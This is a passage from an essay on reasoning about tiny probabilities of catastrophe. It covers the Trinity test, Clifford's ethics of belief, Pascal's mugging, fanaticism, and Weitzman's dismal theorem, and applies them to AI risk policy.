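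Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, and we think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues again use one in a thousand for the probability of disaster if there is a flaw. The first term is then 0.000000001 × 0.999, or almost exactly one in a billion, and the second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

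The result depends heavily on the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, which is the hardest number to estimate:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Second term | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

If disaster is impossible according to a calculation, any remaining probability of disaster comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong. So Bethe could have been right that ignition was impossible according to the physics he knew, while someone less sure of that physics could reasonably have given it a small probability.

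A flaw can be in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals which estimated that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physicists may do better, but the Los Alamos laboratory made a serious mistake in 1954. Its designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the theory well and knew that the stakes were high, so neither guarantees that a model will include everything that matters.

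Some physicists have nevertheless offered much smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster involving black holes. The calculation may give that result, but it is much too small to be anyone's overall credence, because nobody is sure enough that a long argument contains no relevant error.

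But a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. An earlier collider in New York State ran for five years on the basis of a safety report that ignored a subtle bias. The report used the earth's survival as evidence that natural collisions are harmless, although nobody would be around to notice if they weren't. When two researchers corrected for this, their estimate of the risk was lower than the original. Ord and colleagues think it would be overly bold, without a substantive argument, to put the chance of disaster below 0.15% if a safety argument is flawed. But many mistakes have no bearing on whether the world ends, and the one in the collider report is a fairly good example.

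Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything, even though no argument is perfectly safe from error. They say that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. The possibilities didn't cancel out at Trinity, because Teller had described a specific way in which setting off the bomb could kill everyone. In a case like that, it helps to have a second argument that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. The difficulty of igniting deuterium later gave physicists something close to an independent second argument.

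For AI, the formula mainly affects people with extreme estimates. Suppose someone has an argument that the risk of catastrophe is one in a million, is 95% sure of the argument, and would otherwise put the risk at 2%. Their overall estimate should be about 0.1%, a thousand times the argument's figure. Someone whose argument makes catastrophe 99% likely has to lower their estimate for the same reason. Someone whose argument puts the risk at 10% has little to correct, unless the argument is quite likely to be wrong and their alternative estimate is very different.

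### Clifford's shipowner and James's reply

None of this settles whether the physicists had a right to their confidence. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship. He doubts that it is safe, but an overhaul would be expensive. So he reminds himself that it has come through many storms, trusts in Providence, and talks himself into sincerely believing that it is safe. He collects the insurance when it sinks.

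Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths. He thinks the shipowner would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because the evidence he had gave him no right to believe it was safe. Clifford's general rule is that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

By this standard, the people who ordered the test can't defend themselves by pointing out that the air didn't ignite. A better defence is that they looked into the risk beforehand. Bethe did the calculation before anyone had built a bomb, and Teller, who had raised the worry, made sure that someone checked it. The shipowner, by contrast, stifled his doubts. Compton is harder to judge. If Bethe was right that Compton never saw the calculations and went on worrying, Compton didn't believe too easily, but he did let a test go ahead that he wasn't sure was safe.

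Clifford thinks people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence is too thin for belief, because the results of acting supply the missing evidence. This is sensible advice for testing a new engine, but much worse advice for a test that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it if it went wrong.

Clifford's rule also applies to people who raise alarms. In his second story, agitators sincerely accuse their neighbours of stealing children without having made a fair inquiry. Clifford thinks they are just as much to blame if the neighbours turn out to be guilty. Someone who announces that AI will kill us all after reading one frightening essay is in a similar position, even if the prediction comes true.

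The philosopher William James replied to Clifford in an 1896 lecture. He thought that people may sometimes let their hopes decide what to believe, provided the choice is live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if both options seem like real possibilities to the person making it. It is forced if waiting amounts to picking one side. It is momentous if the opportunity is rare, the stakes are high and the decision may be irreversible, as with an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole. James added that Clifford's rule itself reflects a preference, since it treats falling into error as worse than missing a truth.

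James's reply is persuasive in cases like friendship, where trusting someone before the evidence is in can help make them trustworthy. The choice at Trinity was momentous and, for Compton, apparently live, but James permits belief ahead of the evidence only when the question can't be decided on intellectual grounds, and the physicists could calculate. Nor would anyone's faith have changed how nitrogen behaves. I think the same is true of most beliefs about AI catastrophe. Hope may keep a safety researcher working on a difficult problem, but it is no evidence that the problem has a solution. James's expedition also differs from Trinity because its members agree to go, whereas almost nobody had consented to the risk of the test.

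### Rudner and the cost of being wrong

Clifford tells us not to believe on insufficient evidence, but he doesn't say how much is sufficient. The philosopher Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), argued that the amount depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. No hypothesis is completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. We should want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, inductive risk.

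One of Rudner's examples was the atomic bomb. He wanted to know how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur, why they had thought it high enough, and whether they had consciously considered the problem in that form. Buck's article offered an answer to the first question six years later, but we don't have strong reason to believe it.

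Many scientists would object that their job is only to report the probability, and that other people should decide what to do about it. Rudner replied that anyone who reports a probability of *p* has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. He was right, but a scientist can still leave much of the decision to others by reporting a range or explaining how the figure would change under other assumptions. His reply is more convincing when combined with the argument-failure formula. A physicist who announces a risk of one in a billion, without mentioning that the calculation could be wrong, has accepted the whole argument as sound on everyone else's behalf. Doing so requires a great deal of evidence when billions of lives depend on the figure.

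In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) applies the same idea to AI, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, to avoid missing someone who is, and criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that people who want to set aside the risk of AI catastrophe have to meet a much higher standard of proof than people who want to take it seriously.

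That seems right if taking a risk seriously means investigating it, but it is less clear what else taking it seriously commits us to. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. But we can't work out from an accident rate alone what we should give up to reach it. A society might reasonably spend a few million dollars to address a one in a million risk and still refuse to give up a decade of medical progress to do so.

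### When a precaution is worth its cost

A more general form of the test applied earlier to AI policies, where the loss was 8 billion lives, makes the difference explicit. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss if it happens, *C* the cost of a precaution, and *e* the share of the expected loss that the precaution removes. The precaution removes an expected loss of *peL*, so it is worthwhile when

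*C* < *peL*,

that is, when

*p* > *C* / (*eL*).

The rule assumes that *C* and *L* are in the same units and that a sure loss is no worse than a gamble with the same expected loss. *C* should also include losses from false alarms. Unlike most versions of the precautionary principle, the rule requires a probability, or at least a reason to think the probability is above the threshold.

Suppose the shipowner's overhaul costs £2,000 and would remove four fifths of the danger, and we value the ship and everyone aboard at £1 million. The threshold is 2,000 / (0.8 × 1,000,000), or one in 400. He should pay if the chance of sinking is higher than that, even if he reasonably believes that the ship will arrive.

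Trinity is more complicated, because another month of calculation could have saved lives only if it uncovered a danger and the physicists then cancelled the test. So *e* is the chance that a month's work would reveal the danger if there was one. Say that this chance is a half, and that the delay would prolong the war and lead to 50,000 more deaths (both figures are invented). With 2.3 billion lives at stake, the delay is worthwhile only if the risk of ignition is above about one in 23,000. If the delay would lead to 1,000 more deaths instead, the threshold falls to just under one in a million. A risk of three in a million would therefore justify a delay that led to 1,000 deaths, but not one that led to 50,000.

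We can also use the rule to work backwards from Compton's limit to the value it implies for the project. Abandoning the bomb would have removed the whole risk, so *e* is 1. Someone who would abandon it once the risk reached three in a million values the project at about 7,000 lives. That is surprisingly little for a weapon its builders hoped would help win a world war. Perhaps Compton was also counting future generations, which would make *L* far larger, but it is at least as likely that he never made the calculation.

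### Acting on a possibility without believing it

Clifford's rule and the precaution rule don't conflict, because one is about what to believe and the other is about what to do. People insure their houses without believing that they will burn down, and someone can give money to AI safety while thinking that catastrophe has a 2% chance and that everything will probably be fine. It would be a mistake to believe in catastrophe because you have paid to prevent it, and equally a mistake to demand proof that a disaster is coming before paying for a cheap precaution.

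Values determine how bad a loss is, what we would give up to avoid it, and how much more work to do before relying on an answer, but they shouldn't affect the estimate of *p* itself. The shipowner was entitled to count the cost of the overhaul as a reason against it, but he shouldn't have let it influence his judgment of whether the ship was sound. If he would have judged the ship less seaworthy had someone else offered to pay for the overhaul, his belief was wishful thinking.

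The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows how easily people confuse the two. Price recounts how engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, warned that the cold would make a launch too dangerous. NASA officials objected angrily, and one asked whether he was supposed to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and all seven crew members died. A long delay was a reasonable concern, but it had no bearing on whether the boosters' rubber seals would work in the cold. NASA's management had been aiming for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100.

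AI companies have similar reasons to hurry, and campaigners against them may have reasons to find the danger large. Häggström compares the closing sentence of the 1946 report with OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the model it released in 2023. The GPT-4 report concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". OpenAI released it anyway, and nothing catastrophic happened, but by Clifford's standard that outcome does not justify the decision. The physicists of 1945 had a theory that explained why the air should not burn. Nobody has a comparable theory of what an AI model will do outside the tests it has been given, so the chance that the safety argument is flawed is presumably much higher than one in a thousand. Häggström therefore thinks that developers should have to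 show that the risk is small before they release a model. That is a reasonable place to put the burden of proof, though how small the risk must be still depends on what would be lost by waiting.

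## Pascal's mugging: tiny probabilities of enormous value

The precaution rule, *C* < *peL*, sets no lower limit on the probability *p*. The rule justifies any cost, however far-fetched the disaster, if the loss *L* is big enough. So anyone can exploit a person who follows the rule by inventing a terrible enough disaster.

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, posed the puzzle that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. He offers no evidence, but it is hard to be completely certain that he is lying, and even a tiny probability that he is telling the truth, multiplied by that many deaths, outweighs five dollars. The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story in 2009 with a reward in place of the threat. His victim first estimates the chance that the mugger will keep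 a promise, whatever he promises, and the mugger then offers a reward big enough to make up for the low probability.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek imagines a shifty man who asks for pocket change and promises in return to cast a spell that prevents a quadrillion deaths in another dimension. If there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth, paying him saves 1,000 lives in expectation, far more than the same money could save anywhere else.

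Bigger promises deserve less belief, but this protects the victim only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows. However large the promises get, one a million times bigger must be at least a million times less credible. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the evidence always worked out that way. A victim who lowers the probability just to avoid paying is, like Clifford's shipowner, believing what suits him rather than what the evidence supports.

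The puzzle gets its name from Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that someone unsure whether God exists should bet on God, since heaven is infinitely good and a religious life requires only a finite sacrifice. But expected value can't rank options when their values are infinite. If betting on God has infinite expected value, so does tossing a coin to decide whether to bet, because half of infinity is still infinity. The mugger's argument is harder to dismiss because it needs only a very large finite payoff.

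### Fanaticism and the devil's bargain

We can't avoid the problem by ignoring every unlikely outcome. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, describes Kayla, who has a slight cough and skips her mother's birthday party because her grandfather will be there. The cough is almost certainly an allergy, but it has a small chance of being Covid. Most people would think she is right to skip the party, even though her sacrifice is probably pointless.

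Fanaticism is the extreme form of this reasoning. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines it as the view that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that a chance ε of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for sure. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks there is no upper limit to how good things can get is a fanatic in this sense, because *V* only has to be greater than *v* / ε. Such a person would give up a certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a one in a billion chance of saving slightly more than a trillion.

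Wilkinson admits that this is counterintuitive but thinks our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These findings show that people neglect risks they should take seriously, but they are weaker evidence that our intuitions are wrong about a one-in-a-trillion chance, because someone can understand exactly how small that chance is and still refuse to let a thousand people die for it.

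*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives a better argument for fanaticism. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9% of the time. You agree, and he offers a hundred years at 99.9% of the previous probability. After 50,000 swaps, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

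The devil can get there faster if each swap lowers the probability by 1%:

| Swaps | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 10 | 10 billion | About 90% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | About 37% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 2,000 | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | About 2 in a billion |

Every swap looks like a good deal, since it multiplies the reward by ten and barely lowers the odds of winning. But the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such gambles has one of three unpleasant features.

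A theory of how to value gambles may be reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical, and recommend taking all 2,000 swaps. It may be timid, and allow someone at some point to refuse a swap that slightly lowers the probability of winning, *however much* it increases the reward. (Refusing a tenfold increase isn't enough, because the devil could offer a millionfold increase instead.) Or it may be non-transitive, so that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C. Someone who prefers each new ticket to the one before, but also prefers the first to the last, will pay the devil a small fee for every swap, pay him again to get the original ticket back, and then be willing to repeat the whole series.

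Beckstead and Thomas give a reason to doubt timidity, which probably sounds like the easiest of the three to accept. In their example, a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Changing it so that a win saves 10,000 lives, except for one win in a hundred that saves 999, is clearly an improvement. We could then keep making similar changes, each time multiplying the usual prize by ten and saving one fewer life in the rare case. After 1,000 changes, the rare case saves nobody, and there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. A timid person who thinks no prize could make up for the drop from 10% to 9.9% has to reject at least one of these changes, even though each saves only one fewer life in the rare case and ten times as many in every other win.

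Being undecided between moral theories doesn't help much either. Many philosophers recommend averaging over the moral theories one finds plausible, as Chappell averages over models of risk. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if we do this by maximising expected utility, any credence in a reckless theory makes us reckless too.

### Wilkinson's ancient civilisations

Wilkinson's main arguments concern people we can't affect. Parfit objected to some moral theories because they made the happiness of the ancient Egyptians relevant to decisions today. Wilkinson's updated version of this "Egyptology objection" is that theories that reject fanaticism have the same problem.

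A simplified version, adapted from *Tiny probabilities of great value*, shows how this happens. You can add one happy life to the world for certain, or take a 1% chance of adding 101. You also don't know how many happy lives a lost civilisation contained. There is a 1% chance that it contained none, and a 0.99% chance of each number from 1 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the gamble pays off exactly when the civilisation contained none. The chances for the total number of happy lives, ancient and new, are then:

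| Total happy lives | If you choose the certain life | If you choose the gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.99% |
| Each number from 2 to 100 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 101 | 0.99% | 1% |

The gamble is better by a very weak standard called stochastic dominance, which few decision theorists reject. For every total, the gamble gives at least as good a chance of reaching it, and it gives a better chance of reaching 2 or more. The same construction works for a one in a billion chance of a billion and one lives. So someone who would normally turn down that gamble has to accept it when they are unsure about ancient history in this particular way, even though nothing they do can affect the ancients.

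Wilkinson's Indology objection goes further. Suppose the gamble has no connection with the lost civilisation. With the right kind of uncertainty about the past, the gamble can still stochastically dominate the certain life. But if a historian told you how many happy lives there were, then as an opponent of fanaticism you would prefer the certain life again, whatever the number. So you prefer the gamble now while knowing that you would reject it if you learned more.

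Russell finds neither kind of argument persuasive. Both depend on principles that sound obvious, such as that distant events we can't affect are irrelevant to what we should do. But Russell shows that this principle leads to contradiction when a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes. He constructs two lotteries for happy lives that are each clearly worse than a third. Yet running one of the two here and the other in a distant galaxy always produces exactly as many happy lives as running the third in both places. A restricted version of the principle avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism, but we need a reason to accept only the restricted version.

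Fanatics also have problems with infinite gambles. Suppose you own a ticket for a game in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. You receive 2 happy years if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on, plus one extra year in every case. The expected number of years is infinite, so a fanatic prefers an unplayed game to any finite prize. If you are a fanatic, you will therefore pay $100 to exchange whatever you win for a ticket to a fresh game without the extra year. If you foresee this, you will pay $50 beforehand to prevent the exchange, which means paying to keep a ticket you already own. Nobody will ever sell such a ticket, and philosophers disagree about how much infinite cases can tell us about finite ones. Russell says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

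In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk argues for a limited form of fanaticism without relying on infinities or ancient history. A volcano threatens two islands, with one person on the small island and four on the large one. Your boat is certain to reach the small island but has a one in three chance of reaching the large one. If all five people are equally likely to be the one on the small island, heading for the small island gives each of them a 1 in 5 chance of being rescued. Heading for the large island gives each a 4 in 15 chance, which is better for everybody.

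Kowalczyk argues that it shouldn't matter whether you know who is on which island, since the number of people you save is the same. The argument also works if the chance of reaching the large island is one in a million, provided more than a million people live there. I find this the most persuasive argument for fanaticism, because none of the people in danger would want you to ignore the small chance. But it shows only which choice is *better*, and Kowalczyk points out that you need a further argument to show what anyone ought to do.

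### Capping value or ignoring tiny probabilities

One way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on value. If no outcome is more than 1,000 times as good as a given good outcome, then a one in a million chance of even the best possible future is worth less than that good outcome for certain. A limit may be plausible for the length of one life, since a person who already has a million happy years might not gain much from another million. It is less plausible for the number of people rescued, because the billionth person values survival as much as the first.

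If value has a limit, how much good we do by ending extreme poverty on earth also depends on distant galaxies. If they already contain enough happy lives to bring the universe close to the limit, ending that poverty would have almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas find that hard to believe, and so do I.

Tarsney (2023) explains in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that a limit on value does not make all small chances unimportant either. Suppose that the best possible future counts as 1, extinction as 0, and the future we expect if we survive as 0.999, with a 5% risk of extinction. Any improvement that helps only if we survive, however large, adds less than 0.95 × 0.001, or 0.00095. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points adds 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001, which is more than any such improvement can add. If the expected future were even closer to the limit, a smaller cut would be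 enough.

The other escape is to ignore very small probabilities, which Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter in 1714. Bradley Monton and Nicholas J. J. Smith have recently defended versions of this idea. Smith's version permits us to ignore such probabilities but doesn't require it. Petra Kosonen, who wrote *Tiny probabilities of great value*, is among the idea's critics.

Ignoring every probability below a simple cut-off doesn't work. If ten million people each hold one ticket in a fair lottery, each ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning. Someone who ignores everything below one in a million would have to ignore every possible winner and conclude that nobody will win. The result also depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. Ten more years of happy life might have a probability of a half, but we could divide that outcome into billions of slightly different lives,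 each with a probability below the cut-off.

A better version, which Beckstead and Thomas call tail discounting, ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small fraction at each end, such as the worst and best 0.01%, except to break ties. How we divide up the outcomes then makes no difference. But this version remains timid, so the raffle is still a problem for it.

Kaczmarek thinks that people who look for a probability cut-off have misunderstood why the mugger is absurd. In his second example, a warlord asks for your pocket change. In return, if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days' time, she will release medicine that would save millions of children. If her offer had the same expected value as the mugger's, most people would still give money only to the warlord, so they can't be objecting to small probabilities in general. The difference is that snow in Los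 Angeles is rare but fits our understanding of the world, while interdimensional magic would overturn it. Kaczmarek proposes that we may ignore outcomes that are possible only on accounts of the world that we barely believe.

I think this describes why people walk away from muggers better than any numerical cut-off does. But it gives no protection against an equally small chance of an equally large reward that comes about in an ordinary way. It also requires us to decide how little we have to believe an account before we can ignore it, so Kaczmarek still needs a probability threshold, even if he applies it to theories instead of outcomes.

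### When 10,000 people each ignore a small chance

People who ignore small probabilities can do great harm as a group. In the safety programme described earlier, 10,000 people together cut the risk of AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, so each has a 1 in 10 million chance of making the difference. If they all ignore any probability below one in a million, none of them takes part, and the 8 million lives the programme would have saved in expectation are lost.

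If the same people met to decide whether the programme should go ahead, they would all vote for it, because its 1 in 1,000 chance of averting the catastrophe is a thousand times their cut-off. But each of them would then decline to take part, because their own chance of making a difference is below the cut-off.

The same thing happens with repeated risks. If 1,000 chemical plants each ignore a one in a million daily risk of explosion, there is about a two in three chance that at least one explodes within three years.

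Someone could avoid this by applying the cut-off to the probability of the catastrophe and not to their own chance of preventing it. The catastrophe has a probability of about 5% whether or not one more person joins, which is far above the cut-off. If one contributor lowers it from 5% to 4.99999%, that whole reduction counts. But then the cut-off doesn't restrain people who work on AI safety, who can reason exactly as they would if they maximised expected value. Tarsney makes the same point about tail discounting. It rules out accepting an offer like the mugger's, where the good outcome itself is extremely improbable, but it doesn't rule out working for a tiny reduction in a substantial risk.

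To block that too, we would have to ignore small *differences* in probability, which Tarsney shows can lead us to accept a certain loss. Suppose you are due to live another 1,000,001 happy days, and somebody will draw one ball from an urn of balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You can accept a deal that gives you one extra day whatever happens but takes away 1,000,001 days if ball 1 comes out. A second deal does the same for ball 2, and so on up to ball 1,000,000. If you ignore any difference in probability of one in a million or less, you will accept every deal. You will then gain a million days and lose 1,000,001 whichever ball comes out, leaving you a day worse off.

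Someone who always ignores small differences can avoid this result only by denying at least one of three claims: that preferences shouldn't be circular, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and that any outcome could be at least slightly better. Tarsney thinks the first is the easiest to give up, though giving it up would still be a serious drawback.

On the position he favours, a rational person may have no settled preference between a sure benefit and a tiny reduction in a great risk, so he doesn't conclude that we should all be fanatics. They can often take the sure benefit, as long as they keep track of the deals they have already accepted and stop before these add up to a certain loss. This view is less tidy than either extreme, but it explains why one reasonable person might join the safety programme and another might not.

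### Whether AI risk is a Pascalian case

Most published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are not tiny. Even the 0.12% given by the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project is about 1 in 800, and people routinely insure against smaller risks. An AI catastrophe also wouldn't violate known physics, as the mugger's spell would. Someone who puts the probability at one in a trillion may reasonably treat AI like the mugger, but they need a very strong argument for that figure, because such arguments can easily contain mistakes.

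An individual's chance of making a difference is often tiny, and people usually mean this when they call AI safety a Pascal's mugging. Tarsney compares it to voting. A candidate already has some ordinary chance of winning, and your vote raises it very slightly. Suppose the better candidate would benefit each of 50 million people by £100, and you have a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. Your vote is then worth £500 to the country in expectation, a good return on an hour of your time. Some people think voting is a waste of time, but hardly anyone thinks it is fanatical.

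The comparison is helpful, but voters have two advantages. They know that a vote for a candidate can't make that candidate lose, and they can estimate the chance of a tie from polls and past elections. A contributor to AI safety has no such record. Kowalczyk explains why this is more serious when the probability is very small. Suppose a reliable expert says a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which is 1.25 lives in expectation. If the expert could be wrong by as little as 1 in 100 quadrillion in either direction, the true expected value could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 lives. The donor can't be confident that the donation is better than saving one life for certain.

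Someone with a 1 in 10 million chance of averting an AI catastrophe can tolerate a much larger error. If the true chance is half the estimate, the contribution still saves 400 expected lives. But an error larger than the estimate could mean the contribution does harm. A strict maximiser would answer that we should average over the possible errors, and that if the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the average equals the original estimate. That is correct, but it helps only someone with reason to think the errors balance.

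If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, there is a limit to how small a probability can justify acting. Anyone whose chance of averting the catastrophe is below 1 in 8 billion should save one life for certain instead, if they can. Nobody can get round this limit by promising a larger reward, because we can check the world's population.

The stopping point practically disappears if we count everyone who might ever live. Tarsney quotes Bostrom's estimate that an interstellar civilisation could support the digital equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 10³⁰ would be worth 10²⁰ lives, more than ten billion times the number of people alive today. No one can estimate the effect of a donation anywhere near that precisely. I think this argument is a lot like the mugger's, although the people who make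 it are sincere and have given reasons for their number. Someone can reject it and still accept the case for AI safety based on people alive now.

Governments have little reason to dismiss AI safety as a mugging. A government that can fund the whole safety programme is considering a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is well above the cut-offs of one in a million and 0.01% used as examples here. Governments also make thousands of decisions about small risks, so ignoring all such risks could easily lead to a disaster. But a government should be suspicious of any proposal that looks worthwhile only after someone multiplies its effect by 10⁵². It can test a proposal by leaving out everyone who doesn't exist yet and checking whether it is still worth its cost.

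An individual has more freedom, but the fact that one person will probably make no difference is not a good enough reason to refuse to join the programme, because the programme would collapse if everyone reasoned that way. This argument applies only when there are thousands of others whose efforts add up, so it doesn't support one person's private scheme to save the world. Even where there is such a group, Tarsney's middle position allows a person to prefer a job that will certainly help someone. How much anyone must sacrifice for a small chance of preventing a catastrophe also depends on how demanding morality is.

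## Climate tail risk: precaution, hedging and waiting

Climate economists have argued for years about a problem much like Pascal's mugging, but without the supernatural claims. Greenhouse gases warm the planet by an uncertain amount, with a small chance that the warming is disastrous. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that this small chance could matter more to policy than all the likely outcomes.

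Weitzman started from 22 studies of how far the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. A simple average of them gave a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. Warming would also release gases now locked in permafrost and bogs, so he raised these figures to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called them "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and they now look too high. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it very likely that a doubling would cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming. But his main result, which he named the dismal theorem, doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

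### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Suppose there is an endless series of ever worse possible disasters, each half as likely as the one before. If each is also one and a half times as bad, it adds three quarters as much to the expected loss as the previous one, and the total approaches four times the first disaster's share. If each is three times as bad, it adds more than the previous one, and the total grows without limit. The dismal theorem gives conditions under which the expected loss grows without limit in this way.

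One condition is that the probabilities fall slowly, and Weitzman thought this follows from how little we can learn about rare events. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation. The chance of a result more than ten standard deviations below the average is about 1 in 10²³. If we have to estimate the standard deviation from ten observations, the chance of a result more than ten *estimated* standard deviations below the average is about 1 in 1.3 million. More observations would reduce that chance, but with any finite number of them, the extreme probabilities still fall more slowly than on the bell curve. A distribution whose extreme probabilities fall this slowly is called fat-tailed.

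The other condition is that losses mount quickly. Weitzman assumed that losing a dollar hurts more the less you have, and that the hurt has no limit as consumption approaches zero. Let *y* be how far consumption falls, measured on a logarithmic scale so that each further step divides it by the same factor. Far out in the tail, the harm from losing one more unit of consumption, weighted by its probability, behaves like

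e^(*ηy*) / *y*^(*n* + *k*),

where *η* measures aversion to risk, *n* the number of observations and *k* the strength of prior knowledge. The top of the fraction eventually outgrows the bottom whatever *n* and *k* are. (Strictly, the theorem is about how much we should give up today to have one more unit of consumption for certain in the future. That amount has no upper limit.)

Weitzman knew that an infinite answer is useless and that anyone can avoid it by setting a minimum below which consumption can't fall. He set one by assuming that society values its survival at some multiple of its consumption, much as economists put a finite value on reducing a person's risk of death. The answer then depends on the multiple. If it is 1,000, society should give up about 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. The same formula gives 33% for a multiple of 100 and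 about 5% for a multiple of 10.

Half a per cent is lower than most published estimates for AI, so this argument may call for action on a radical scale. It could justify anything from a moderate tax to giving up most of what we have, depending on a multiple that nobody knows how to measure. Weitzman admitted that he didn't know how much extra caution his theorem calls for, and that taking it too literally might stop all progress.

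### Nordhaus's reply

In the discussion draft *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) accepted the mathematics of the dismal theorem but thought that its assumptions rarely hold. He used building codes to explain what the theorem requires. Suppose that planning for the worst earthquake in 100 years means building at least 100 metres from a fault. As we plan for the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, then 10,000 and so on, the safe distance usually soon stops changing much, because the rarer earthquakes aren't bad enough to make up for their rarity. If the theorem applied, the distance would keep growing, to 200 metres, 400, 1,000 and beyond, and no distance would be best.

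For that to happen, near-zero consumption has to be infinitely bad. Nordhaus imagined an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original assumption, we should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves this way, and it is hard to see why one should.

For the expected harm to be infinite, the probabilities of larger losses also have to fall slowly enough. Nordhaus examined how far output per person had dropped over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Drops of more than half were surprisingly common, at about 1% of the observations. But larger drops became rare so quickly that the expected harm would be infinite only if *η* were about 4, instead of Weitzman's 2. That would mean people were much more averse to risk than they normally seem to be.

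This evidence is weaker than it looks. Wars and collapsing commodity prices caused most of the drops, and the affected countries could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid. A disaster that struck every country at once might be far worse, and Weitzman's point was that we can't tell from past data how likely such a disaster is.

Nordhaus's more important objection is that the theorem includes no policies. It concerns how bad our prospects are, but we need to know how much a policy would improve them. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, they would be irrelevant to what we should do, however much they added to the expected loss. Likewise, showing that the expected loss from an AI catastrophe is enormous supports premise 2, that the stakes are enormous, but not premise 3, that some act available to us improves the odds.

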